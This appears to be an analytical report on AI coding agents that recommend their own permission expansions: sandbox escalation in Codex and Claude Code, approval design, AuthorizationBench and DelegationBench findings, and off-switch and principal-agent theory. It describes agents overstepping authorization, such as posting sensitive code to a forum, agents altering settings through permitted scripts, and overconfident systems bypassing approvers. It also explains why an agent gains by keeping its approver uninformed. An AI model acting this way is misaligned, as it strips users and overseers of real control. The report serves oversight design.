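# Automated systems that may recommend more authority for themselves but cannot grant it

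## The arrangement and the terms needed to discuss it

Some automated systems can recommend an increase in their own authority but cannot grant it. A person, or sometimes a committee or a second machine, has to agree first. AI agents that write software work this way, and so, roughly, does a public agency that asks its legislature for wider powers. The arrangement is useful because a system often runs into an outdated limit before anyone else notices it, so its requests provide information, while the decision stays with somebody who answers for the consequences. Whether the decision really stays there depends on details that a short definition leaves out, and a single case can show most of them.

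### A blocked command

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, consists of a language model and a program that lets the model read and edit a user's files and run commands on the user's computer. By default those commands run in a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system imposes on a program. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default sandbox lets Codex write only to the current project folder and temporary folders, and turns off network access.

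Suppose a user asks Codex to fix a bug and publish the fix. Codex can edit and test the code inside the sandbox. To publish the fix, it has to run `git push`, which sends saved changes to a shared server over a network connection. The sandbox blocks that connection, so the command fails.

When the sandbox blocks a command, OpenAI instructs the model to run it again with a flag that requests execution outside the sandbox, without first discussing it with the user in the chat. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* describes the flag and an accompanying field in which the model gives a one-sentence reason. OpenAI's staff can adjust how readily the model makes such requests by editing a sentence in its instructions. Early in 2026, Codex sometimes mistook a failed download for an ordinary network fault and quietly gave up. In *Clarify escalation guidance for sandbox-related network failures*, daniel-oai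 (2026) rewrote the instructions so that such errors would lead to a request.

The request may also include a proposed rule, which would let every later command that starts with a given prefix, meaning its opening words, run outside the sandbox. Hurd (2026) edited the instructions for these proposals in February 2026, in *fix(core) Request Rule guidance tweak*. Under the edited instructions, the model should choose a prefix that will cover similar future requests, which should rarely be the whole command. It should avoid prefixes so broad that a user would be unwise to accept them, such as `python3`, and must not propose a rule for destructive commands like `rm`, which deletes files. The edit also made proposing a rule optional; the model had previously been instructed to suggest one with each request.

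Now the user decides. Apart from refusing, the user can approve the command once or, as OpenAI (2026) explains in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, approve that type of action for the rest of the session. The user can also save the rule. OpenAI's *Rules*, in its text of May 2026, describes what happens then: Codex writes the rule to a file in the user's settings, and future runs skip the prompt. For `git push` the saved rule would look like this:

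```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "push"],
    decision = "allow",
)
```

It is two words long and applies to much more than the request that prompted it. The table shows how OpenAI's matching rules treat a few commands, assuming no other rule covers them.

| Command | User approved `git push origin main` once | User saved the rule for `git push` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `git push origin main`, now | runs | runs |
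| the same command next week | Codex asks again | runs |
| `git push --force origin main`, which can overwrite colleagues' work on the server | Codex asks | runs |
| `git push` to a different server | Codex asks | runs |
| `git -C ../other push` | Codex asks | Codex asks, because the opening words differ |
| `git push && rm -rf build` | Codex asks | Codex asks, because it checks the `rm` part separately |

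The same prompt lets the user approve one push or save the rule. A user approving one push can look at what is in the upload, but saving the rule means judging uploads that do not exist yet. Some of these may come from projects unrelated to today's bug, since the file applies to all of that user's work.

Some users save very broad rules. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, examined Codex traffic inside OpenAI and found "a sizable minority" of users who allow every command that begins with the word `python`. A Python program can do nearly anything on a computer that its user can do, so this rule effectively switches the sandbox off. They also found one settings file that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which lets Codex start a second copy of itself with no sandbox and no prompts. The paper attributes these rules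 to users and does not count how many began as a suggestion from the model. It is therefore evidence that lasting permissions can become very broad, but not that the model persuaded anyone to grant them.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers a choice similar to the one in Codex. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* lists "Yes, and don't ask again" as one of the answers to a permission prompt.

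### Names for the parts

Here, authority means what a system may do without asking, and capability means what it could do if nothing stopped it. The model in Codex can compose a correct `git push` both before and after the user saves the rule, so saving the rule changes its authority but not its capability. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three built-in profiles: one that only reads, one that writes inside the project, and one with no local restrictions. The same model has a different amount of authority under each profile, though its capability stays the same. OpenAI's documentation blurs this distinction a little by describing the sandbox as setting what Codex "can do technically". A blocked command does fail, but the limit comes from the model's surroundings, and the user can quickly lift it.

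An expansion is a change that lets a system do more, or do the same things with less supervision. A contraction is the opposite, as when the user deletes the rule for `git push`. Approving a single push is an exception rather than either of these, because the next push is subject to the same limit. A standing permission, such as the saved rule, covers all future actions of a kind. Much of the research relevant to human approval concerns exceptions, so it is important to identify whether each finding is about exceptions or standing permissions.

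The proposer is the system that recommends expanding its own authority. It does not have to raise every request itself. OpenAI (2025) offered one setting in which the surrounding program automatically passed each failed command to the user, and another in which the model chose when to ask. A model is a proposer in the full sense if it chooses when to ask, gives the reason and drafts the rule.

The approver is the person or body whose consent makes the expansion take effect. In Codex this is the user by default, but the user can hand the job to a second AI agent, an option OpenAI calls Auto-review. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues counted 720 that crossed the sandbox boundary and went to this reviewer, each as a request about a single action. OpenAI describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the list of actions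 that need approval stays the same. The swap could still be an expansion under the definition above if the second agent supervises more loosely than the user would have.

The arrangement also needs an enforcement point, which is the software or institution, outside the proposer, that stops commands nobody has approved. In Codex, this is the sandbox together with the program that reads the rules. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that users can then rely on enforced limits and not only on the agent's intentions. The model is also instructed not to get around approvals by using other tools, but that instruction works only as far as the model follows it. An operating system can block a network connection whether or not the model cooperates. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes limits on files and network access across macOS, Linux and Windows.

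If the model could edit the permissions file, it could grant itself whatever authority it had just recommended. Codex's default sandbox therefore makes a project's existing `.codex` folder, which holds project-level rules, read-only, while leaving the rest of the project editable. *Execpolicy quickstart* (2025) explains that Codex edits the user's own rules file when the user approves a command and adds it to the list. The program surrounding the model makes this edit.

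The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the system acts, and the ceiling is the most authority the system can hold until its principal decides otherwise. A company's administrators can set a ceiling for Codex in a file that users cannot override. The example that OpenAI published from its own deployment permits the read-only and project-writing modes but not unrestricted access, so an employee under that file could not grant unrestricted access even if Codex requested it and the employee agreed. When several rules match a command, Codex applies the strictest, so an administrator's ban on `git push` overrides a user's permission for it. A January 2026 change in *Agent IDE*, a copy of the Codex code adapted by outside developers, returns the reason for a refusal to the model, for instance that pushing is off limits in this project. Previously, the model received only a generic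 notice.

### Levels of automation and of autonomy

Engineers were sorting out divisions of labour like this one long before language models. The best-known scheme is a ten-step scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reproduces a simplified version. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human. The steps in the middle are the relevant ones here:

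- At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action.
- At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves.
- At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead.
- At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the human.

An expansion moves some class of actions up the scale. For example, Codex is a level 5 system at the edge of its sandbox. Once the user saves the rule for `git push`, pushes move to about level 7, and the levels of other actions don't change.

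The scale describes each position but not who proposes moving from one to another, which is the subject of Inagaki's chapter. Airline pilots usually steer by hand during takeoff, often give navigation to the autopilot while cruising, and may take part of it back for the descent, so control passes in both directions during a single flight. Inagaki considers who decides when control passes to be one of the most important issues in such designs, and notes that leaving the decision to the computer may conflict with the principle that the human holds final authority. The Codex arrangement is a compromise in which the computer proposes the shift and the human confirms it.

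Inagaki also reports a refinement by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who rated four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. These separate ratings seem to merit more attention than the single number. By the time a Codex request reaches the user, the model has found the obstacle, worked out an explanation and picked a remedy. Only carrying out the remedy waits for the user, and "level 5" alone does not show how much of the thinking the model has already done.

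The more recent *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without user involvement. It names five levels after the user's role. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and work with the agent. A consultant gives direction and preferences while the agent leads. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, needs a password, or needs sign-off for a consequential step. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency stop.

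They mainly argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy. They illustrate this by describing one imaginary agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and task. A very capable agent can consult its user before every step, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple task. They distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which includes the range of tools an agent has. A program that can only use a calculator but runs all day unwatched has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An expansion, as this report defines it, can raise either. They also propose certificates in which an outside body would state the highest level at which a given agent may operate, which this report would call a ceiling.

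The approver that Feng and colleagues describe signs off on steps within a task, while the approver of a standing permission also changes the terms for later tasks. But they recognize that the first role can turn into the second. Their open questions about the approver level include how to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping" and how a misaligned agent, one whose aims differ from its user's, might exploit an inattentive user to gain more autonomy. They offer no data on either question. They also acknowledge that an agent that needs just one simple approval to do something dangerous poses similar risks to one that needs none.

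Automation bias, the most familiar worry about approvers, is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it. An approver with this bias would accept a proposed rule because Codex had proposed it, without working out which commands the rule covers.

### What has to be settled

An approval is a formality if its outcome does not depend on whether the request deserves approval. A user who studies the prefix, refuses `python3` and accepts `pytest`, a command that runs a project's tests, is making a decision. If the user would have saved either rule, the approval is a formality, even though the prompt, the keystroke and the log entry look the same in both cases.

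The model chose when to ask, what reason to give and how much the rule would cover. OpenAI's staff wrote the instructions behind those choices and decided which answers the user would see. The user has the formal right to say no, but may or may not have real authority, which means effective control over the decision, regardless of who has the right to make it.

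## Where recommending ends and granting begins

A system can recommend more authority for itself but cannot grant it when three conditions hold: the system can request more authority, the request takes effect only when somebody else acts on it, and the system cannot alter the enforcement point, either directly or through a program it is allowed to run.

Codex meets these conditions in its default sandbox because the model drafts the rule for `git push`, the user saves it, and sandboxed commands cannot write to the rules file. If a rule took effect as soon as the model drafted it, the user could see the change but would not be the one approving it.

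The definition specifies who can grant more authority, but not how well that person must use this power. An approval given as a formality therefore still satisfies it, even if the approver never reads the request.

### What counts as more authority

It is not always obvious whether a change gives a system more authority. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) offers a formal way to compare two states of authority. The principal declares a ceiling on an agent's authority. The agent's effective authority is whatever current evidence and policy justify, and it can rise and fall but never exceed that ceiling.

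For two states of authority A and B, Shajari writes A ⪯ B when A is no more permissive than B in any governed dimension. The dimensions include permissions, resources, limits, delegation and required approvals. Let q stand for a request to do something consequential, and let q ⊨ A mean that q satisfies everything A demands. Then A ⪯ B implies:

{q : q ⊨ A} ⊆ {q : q ⊨ B}

If every request that passes under state A also passes under state B, and the two states differ, then moving from A to B is an expansion and moving back is a contraction. Required approvals are one of the dimensions, so removing a required approval also counts as an expansion here.

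Some pairs of authority states can't be ranked by breadth. Suppose a trading agent asks for a higher position limit and offers in return to stop trading one class of shares. Its new authority would be wider in one dimension and narrower in another, which Shajari calls a lateral reconfiguration. The swap may look fair to an approver even if the agent has never used the permission it is giving up, so it seems safer to judge the higher limit as if the agent had requested it alone.

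A change can also appear to restrict a system's authority without doing so. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) defines a delegation envelope as the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action falls inside the envelope if it passes four tests, which cover the meaning of the task, the evidence used, the method and the institutional authority. If every test becomes stricter, the new envelope is guaranteed to fit inside the old one, unless the revision also adds a tool or a role, or splits one broad action into several safer ones. An agent that offers to exchange one broad permission for ten narrow ones is asking for less authority only if the broad permission already covered all ten.

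### Requests that wait until the task is over

Codex asks for standing permissions in the middle of jobs that the user wants finished. Cloudflare, a network and security company, has published a design that separates the request from the job. The design, described in Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, sets a ceiling on each task's authority when the task starts. The software takes the ceiling from a template and lowers it to what both the person who launched the task and the agent service are entitled to. While the task runs, its authority can only shrink. For example, once an agent has read protected data, the software may cut off its access to outside destinations.

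Requests for more authority go through Silverlock's Grant Review Loop, software that compares each template with a log of actual runs. If a permission has gone unused across many successful runs, the software proposes removing it. If the same denial recurs alongside failed work, and both the task definition and the resource owner support the access, it proposes widening the template and attaches the evidence. A policy owner then decides. An approved change applies only to future tasks.

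Silverlock's example is a finance agent that compares a settlement report with two ledgers every night. If it turns out to need a third ledger, then under the loop that night's job fails, and the policy owner later receives a proposal with the record of denials. At least one job fails this way, but nobody has to judge a lasting permission while waiting for a result, and the evidence comes from the enforcement points rather than from the model's own account of what it needed.

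The evidence can still mislead. As Silverlock points out, an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine, and an unused permission may cover a rare recovery procedure. The agent also has some influence over the outcome, because its own attempts fill the log. But unlike the model in Codex, it does not write the reason or draft the new template. Strictly speaking, the review software recommends the expansion for the agent, but together they form a system that recommends its own expansion.

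### Similar arrangements

Several arrangements look much like this one. They differ in who starts a change and in what makes it take effect.

| Arrangement | Who starts the change | What makes it take effect | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommending without granting | the system | somebody else's consent to a lasting change | a user saves the `git push` rule that Codex drafted |
| Approval of single actions | the system | somebody else's consent to one action | a user approves one push |
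| Automation that changes its own level | the system | the system's own decision | a flight computer takes over when it detects that the pilot is overloaded |
| Automation that only the user can change | the user | the user's act | a driver switches cruise control on |
| Promotion by fixed rule | nobody in particular | a rule that somebody adopted earlier | an agent gains a permission after 100 successful runs |

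The difference between approving an action and approving a rule is old. Armesto and Kolb note that institutions usually delegate by approving rules, because approving every action would leave no autonomy to delegate. Their example rule lets a travel agent program rebook a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200.

Real products mix these arrangements. Claude Code's permission modes set which actions Claude can take without asking. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* states that asking Claude in chat to change the mode does not work. The user can change it by pressing a key or using a menu, or sometimes by answering a permission prompt. When Claude needs permission to run a command, the prompt may include the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which is added by the surrounding program, not the model. Choosing it approves the command and, for the rest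 of the session, lets Claude take more actions without asking, so one keystroke grants both an exception and an expansion.

Promotion can also depend on evidence without following a fixed rule. In *Pegasus AI Studio*, Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) describe a website where scientists run large computations with the help of coding agents. The agents have three levels of autonomy. At "assist" the agent only proposes actions, at "approve" it acts but needs consent for riskier steps, and at "autopilot" it acts without confirmation. The default is "approve", and no class of action has yet moved to "autopilot". They say such a move would need evidence that agents can carry out the action reliably without human correction. Their software gathers this evidence by recording what happens after each failed run, but people would still decide what it justifies.

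### Hard cases

Some agents can edit their own settings files, which breaks the third condition. To avoid this, Thareja and colleagues let their agents edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but the agents must always ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder. Otherwise, an agent could change its own permissions by writing to its configuration or to the shell profile, a file of commands that runs when a terminal opens. Claude Code has a similar protection, and it also ignores a project settings file that would start a session in one of the two most permissive modes.

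A system may also be able to grant itself authority indirectly, by running a program that edits its settings file. Anthropic warns that a rule against editing a particular file covers Claude's own editing tools and the file commands that Claude Code recognises, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. If a user forbids edits to the settings file but allows every `python` command, Claude can still change the file through a script unless an operating-system sandbox blocks it. Saved rules for `python` were common enough inside OpenAI that this combination is unlikely to be rare elsewhere. The definition therefore has to cover the programs a system may run as well as its own edits.

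A system could also treat silence as consent. Suppose Codex announced that it would add the rule for `git push` in ten minutes unless the user objected. This arrangement would fail the definition because the timer would put the rule into effect. If a company decided in advance that silence counts as consent, that decision would be the grant, and everything after it would be promotion by fixed rule with a chance to veto. In both cases, the rule would take effect even if the user was away and never saw the announcement. By contrast, when Claude Code runs unattended with nearly all checks off, it denies the few calls that would still have needed an answer from a user.

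In Shajari's model, an agent's authority can increase automatically up to the ceiling. For example, a trading agent might pass its evaluation under the assumption that markets are calm. If a severe disruption makes that assumption false, the evidence no longer applies and the software cuts the agent's authority, perhaps to smaller positions or to recommendations only. New evidence can then restore the authority without anyone's approval. The agent has not granted itself anything, because the principal already granted all authority up to the ceiling and left the timing to a rule. Only raising the ceiling would require the principal's approval again.

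That answer depends on where the evidence comes from. If the agent writes and marks the tests that restore its authority, it controls the input to the rule and can raise its authority to the ceiling at will. A principal who sets a ceiling should therefore expect the agent to reach it. Shajari tested the software in simulated trading, where it reduced and restored authority and rejected orders that relied on an outdated authorisation. These tests show that the software applies its rules in one domain, but they give little evidence of whether the rules are good.

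A system can also change while its authority stays the same. The saved rule for `git push` specifies a command but no model, so a new model inherits the old one's permission. In Shajari's scheme, an agent does not keep its authority just because its name is unchanged. A new model, tool or newly learned skill can trigger a fresh check of whether the evidence still applies.

A user can also ask an agent to suggest its own permissions, as with Claude Code's `/fewer-permission-prompts` command. According to Anthropic's *Commands*, it scans records of past sessions for common read-only tool calls and adds a list of them to the project's settings file, so it writes the list rather than only proposing it. By contrast, Anthropic says that `/auto-mode-setup` produces a draft for the user to review and save, and that with `/doctor` Claude applies fixes after the user confirms.

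In *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve*, Masaoka (2026) describes running the command in May 2026. It went through the 50 most recent sessions, which contained 565 shell commands and 52 calls to external tools. It left out `python3`, which can run arbitrary code, and `rm`, which deletes files, and created a settings file that allowed four tools for searching and reading documentation. Masaoka describes the command presenting candidates and then merging them into the file, but doesn't mention the user accepting the list. In Claude Code's stricter modes, writing to the file's folder should bring up a permission prompt, so the user may still be able to refuse.

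On a generous reading, this case satisfies the definition because someone other than the agent types the command. But the user types it before the list exists, and so agrees to a kind of change without seeing its content. The file also belongs to the project, and teams can share such files through version control, so a colleague who never typed the command could end up with the same permissions. The selection in Masaoka's test was cautious, and four documentation tools are little cause for concern, but the same procedure with a looser filter would let an agent write its own permissions.

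The approver may itself be an AI. In Claude Code's auto mode, the default on several subscription plans, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic presents this as a compromise between reviewing everything by hand and having no guardrails. A second model can count as somebody else if the proposer cannot instruct or alter it. Claude Code's reviewer, like Codex's Auto-review, decides on actions but does not save standing permissions. If such a reviewer could also save rules, people would only appoint it and set a limit that it could not raise.

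### Whether agents stay within their authority

The definition depends heavily on the enforcement point, which would matter less if agents reliably stayed within what their users had authorised. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, using a benchmark called AuthorizationBench.

Zhang and colleagues began with 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and expanded these into 286 tasks across ten areas, including office work, finance and healthcare. Each task has an instruction, completion criteria, and a list of actions outside the assignment. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum, but the user has not authorised it to post. In the run they describe, the agent published sensitive code in a reply from the user's account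 and then reported the correct fix.

AuthorizationBench's test environment deliberately does not block the unauthorised action. The agent also has an authorised way to finish the task and can ask a simulated user, who refuses requests to go beyond the assignment. The benchmark therefore measures what agents do when no enforcement point stops them, rather than how often they get past one.

Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three agent programs. Of the 6,864 runs, 19.2% included an unauthorised action. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's agent program. An AI judge scored the runs, and its verdicts on unauthorised actions matched a human annotator's in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

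More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with systems overstepping in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Competence was not a safeguard either, since 19.1% of the runs that completed the task also overstepped. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led to more unauthorised actions than planted malicious instructions did (23.5% against 17.6%), so a defence that looks only for attackers would miss many of these actions.

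Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised. That seems too strong for everyday use, because the tasks come from cases where an agent had already overstepped, and they put the agent under pressure that could lead it to do so again. But the benchmark may also miss some overstepping, because it counts only the actions listed for each task. The figure is best read as the rate in deliberately difficult situations. It also concerns single actions, and nobody in these tests asked for or received a standing permission.

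Users report the same behaviour outside the laboratory. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described an agent departing from what its user expected, including by overstepping its granted authority. The posts cannot show how common such overstepping is, because people tend to post about memorable failures. In a follow-up with 73 experienced users, the failures they rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. This is a reason to enforce the limit in software rather than rely on users to catch breaches afterwards.

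Agents in AuthorizationBench consulted the user before finishing in only 31.8% of runs. The rate of unauthorised actions was 14.0% in those runs and 21.6% in the others. The difference persisted after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, agent program, reasoning effort and area of work. This does not prove that asking causes restraint, because an agent that recognises a boundary may be more likely both to ask and to hold back.

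How often a model asks depends heavily on how one measures it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios in which a model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Many come in pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, cleaning up generated files means either moving a picture to the trash, where the user can restore it, or deleting it permanently. Ten models judged every scenario five times.

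Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks for the models to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments, but ended only 4.2% of the tasks with a question. The cause is unclear because the two settings differ in several ways. For example, the model sees a proposed action and a menu that mentions permission when judging, but has to come up with the action itself in the tasks. Even so, a developer who tests a model only by asking what it would do will probably overestimate how often it consults its user.

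The form of the question also affects what an approval achieves. Whenever a model stopped to ask, Pochampally gave the same reply, "Yes, go ahead with that action." The model then used the tool in 117 of 120 cases after simple permission questions, but only a third of the time after questions about timing, because "yes" does not answer "now or later?". A request for authority works best when it names one change that the approver can accept or refuse.

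The reference answers in DelegationBench are less certain than its numbers make them look, because they come from three computer-science students who agreed only moderately about when a model should act. In 12 of the pairs, one version of the instruction did not request the action at all. The models nearly always stopped acting in that version, but at least two of the students would have let the model go ahead in 8 of the 12. People disagree about how far an unspoken permission extends, which is a reason to write permissions down.

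### Why a written rule is not enforcement

Written rules help. When Pochampally gave three models explicit policies that settled when to act and when to ask, the models' accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of case, was between 97.3% and 100%. In the other scenarios, difficulties arose where the user's wishes were unclear. AI companies also write down how they want their models to behave, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Such a document can include an instruction not to take authority that nobody gave the model.

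But a rule like that works by influencing what the model tries to do, whether it appears in a public document or a user's prompt. Anthropic draws the same line in Claude Code, where instructions shape what Claude attempts and the program enforces the permission rules. If the model misreads an instruction or overlooks it in a long task, the instruction can't stop the action. Hostile text in a web page or file can make this worse, because the same model reads both that text and the rule. Silverlock says that a limit doesn't count as a boundary if you can talk your way past it.

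Enforcement also has a weakness, because it checks the form of an action and takes little account of its purpose. Anthropic warns that a permission rule meant to limit downloads to GitHub addresses fails to recognise the same download when the command contains an extra space. The agent that posted code on a forum shows a deeper limit. Its user could prevent all posting by withholding the posting tool, but no simple rule can separate welcome replies from unwelcome ones. A user who wants some replies posted has to trust the model's judgment or approve each one.

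## What theory says about who really decides

Software that blocks whatever nobody has approved still cannot make the approver judge well. Economists and computer scientists have built small mathematical models of this problem, in which one party proposes and another consents. The models were designed for robots, companies, school budgets and courtrooms, so their results need some adapting to apply to an AI agent's permissions. The results also come from assumptions rather than data, and real approvers and software plainly violate some of those assumptions.

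### What asking is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action and a human who can switch it off. The robot moves first and can act at once, bypassing the human, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth U to the human, where U may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what U is.

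The original game concerns one action. To apply it to a standing permission, let U be the total value of everything the system would do under the permission that it could not do before. Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. If the system can grant itself the permission, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it has to ask a perfect approver, who refuses every harmful expansion, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it can neither grant nor ask, and nobody else notices the outdated limit, the value is 0. The case for letting a system recommend expansions is that doing so raises the expected value from 0 to 7, and the case against letting it grant them is that doing so lowers the value from 7 to 1.

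Real approvers make mistakes. Let r be the share of good requests that the approver refuses and m the share of bad requests that she approves. The value of asking is then:

7(1 − r) − 6m

| Approver | r | m | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| perfect | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| refuses a tenth of good requests and half of bad ones | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| approves everything | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
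| refuses everything | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An approver who approves everything yields 1, the same as having no approver, and the prompts still interrupt her. An approver who decides by coin toss does worse than no approver. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human's answer does not depend on U, the robot never does better by waiting for it than by taking the better of two options, acting or switching itself off.

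The formula is easier to read with a measure of discrimination, d, which is the approver's refusal rate for bad requests minus the refusal rate for good ones. Since d = (1 − m) − r, the value of asking equals (1 − r) + 6d. When d is zero, the value cannot exceed 1, however many requests the approver refuses. A user who refuses a third of all prompts at random loses a third of the benefit, though she may feel strict.

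In the original paper, the question was whether the robot would choose to ask when it could simply disable the switch. The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here E is the expected value and π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. In the example, Δ is 7 − 1 = 6 with a perfect approver. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when the human is perfectly rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether U is good or bad. The human's answer gives the robot information it lacks, and the robot loses nothing by waiting for it because its only goal is to serve the human's interests.

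This result weakens when the human makes mistakes and the system is overconfident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a "noisily rational" human, who lets the action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. With β = 10, she would approve 73% of the good expansions in the example and 12% of the bad ones, so asking her is worth about 4.4, compared with 1 for acting without asking. But if the system overestimates the share of its expansions that are good, putting it at 95%, it would calculate that granting itself the expansion is worth 8.5 and asking is worth only 6.8. It would then bypass her, even though her approval in fact adds a lot and the system has no aims except hers. An enforcement point outside the system matters partly because it holds even when the system is confident and wrong.

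Sometimes the robot would be right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. They also warn designers against making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, because it will defer readily but do less useful work. This loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from.

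The noisily rational human is probably the least realistic part of the theory. Her mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, which is why she approves so few of the expansions worth −20. A user who clicks through prompts without reading them does not become more careful when a request is dangerous, because she doesn't know it is dangerous. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of belief and human error, and describes the original assumptions about both as typically unrealistic. The game also assumes that waiting has no downside, and it ends after one move. A permission that the user can revoke next week is less risky than the example suggests, provided she learns by then that granting it was a mistake.

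### Who decides when the approver knows less

The off-switch game largely leaves out how the approver learns anything. Aghion and Tirole (1997) built a theory of companies around this question in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, which is where the term "real authority" comes from. In their model, a boss and a subordinate face several possible projects that look alike until somebody investigates. For each of them, at least one project is so bad that neither wants to choose blindly. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and each can raise their own probability through effort.

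If the boss knows, she picks her favourite project whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate knows, he recommends his own favourite, and the boss accepts it because a project that suits him is still worth something to her and she might pick a worse one on her own. If neither knows, they do nothing.

In this setting, the projects are possible changes to a system's authority, the approver is the boss, and the proposer is the subordinate. A coding agent has usually read the error message, the project files and its own plan, while the user has glanced at a prompt. So suppose the approver is informed with probability 0.1 and the proposer with probability 0.9, independently of each other.

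| Approver knows | Proposer knows | How often | Whose choice takes effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | 9% | the approver's |
| yes | no | 1% | the approver's |
| no | yes | 81% | the proposer's, with the approver's consent |
| no | no | 9% | nobody's; nothing changes |

The proposer in effect decides in (1 − E)e = 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, although the approver could refuse every time. Moving the formal right to decide from the approver to the proposer would change the outcome only in the 9% of cases where both are informed.

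That may sound like an argument against the arrangement, but the table also supports letting the system recommend. If it could not, changes would happen only when the approver worked one out for herself, in 10% of cases. With recommendations they happen in 91%. How much she gains from the difference depends on how far her interests and the proposer's coincide. Aghion and Tirole write B for her benefit from her favourite project and αB for her benefit from the proposer's favourite, with α between 0 and 1. Before she subtracts the cost of her own effort, she can expect:

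EB + (1 − E)eαB

With α = 0.5, her benefit is 0.1B + 0.405B, so about four-fifths of it comes from decisions she does not really make.

The approver might try to regain control by checking more, but Aghion and Tirole argue that overruling a subordinate discourages his initiative. His research secures him the private benefit b of his favourite project only if she has not done her own research. An extra unit of effort is therefore worth (1 − E)b to him, which shrinks as E grows. If the cost of his effort is a simple quadratic, his best choice is e = 1 − E, which fits the numbers above. Suppose she raises E from 0.1 to 0.5, so that e falls from 0.9 to 0.5. If α is 0.5, her expected benefit rises from 0.505B to 0.625B. If α is 0.9, it falls from 0.829B to 0.725B. When their interests are that close, the extra checking leaves her worse off even if it takes her no effort.

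Overruling probably doesn't discourage software in the same way. A developer can set how readily an agent makes requests, as OpenAI does with Codex. But overruling could still have a similar effect indirectly, since a developer who sees users refuse most requests has a reason to make the agent propose less.

A proposer with its own interests also has reason to keep the approver uninformed. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate can give his boss information that makes her own research easier. He gains from doing so only if β is greater than e, where β is the share of his best benefit that he would get from her favourite project and e is the probability that he is informed himself. If e is 0.9, he helps her only if her choice would give him more than nine-tenths of his best benefit. Otherwise he does better to keep her uninformed, because he then gets his way most of the time. A better-informed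 proposer is therefore more useful to consult but has less to gain from helping anyone check its work.

Urgency and overload shift real authority further. In one version of the theory, the boss can begin checking only after she receives the proposal, and every hour of checking delays the benefit. Let h be the chance per hour, at the start, that checking reveals her best option, and T the number of hours for which the decision will matter. Leaving aside any discounting of the future, she should approve at once if:

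α/(1 − α) ≥ hT

With α = 0.5 and h = 0.1, she should approve without checking if the decision matters for ten hours or less. It may therefore be sensible to approve a single `git push` without checking if it matters only for the next hour. But a saved rule for `git push` could stay in force for years, so the same formula favours checking it first. When a prompt offers both options in the middle of a job, the user can easily approve the saved rule as habitually as a single command. Overload also encourages approval without checking, because a boss who supervises many subordinates has less attention for each. In Aghion and Tirole's account, she endorses many projects that are not the best for her.

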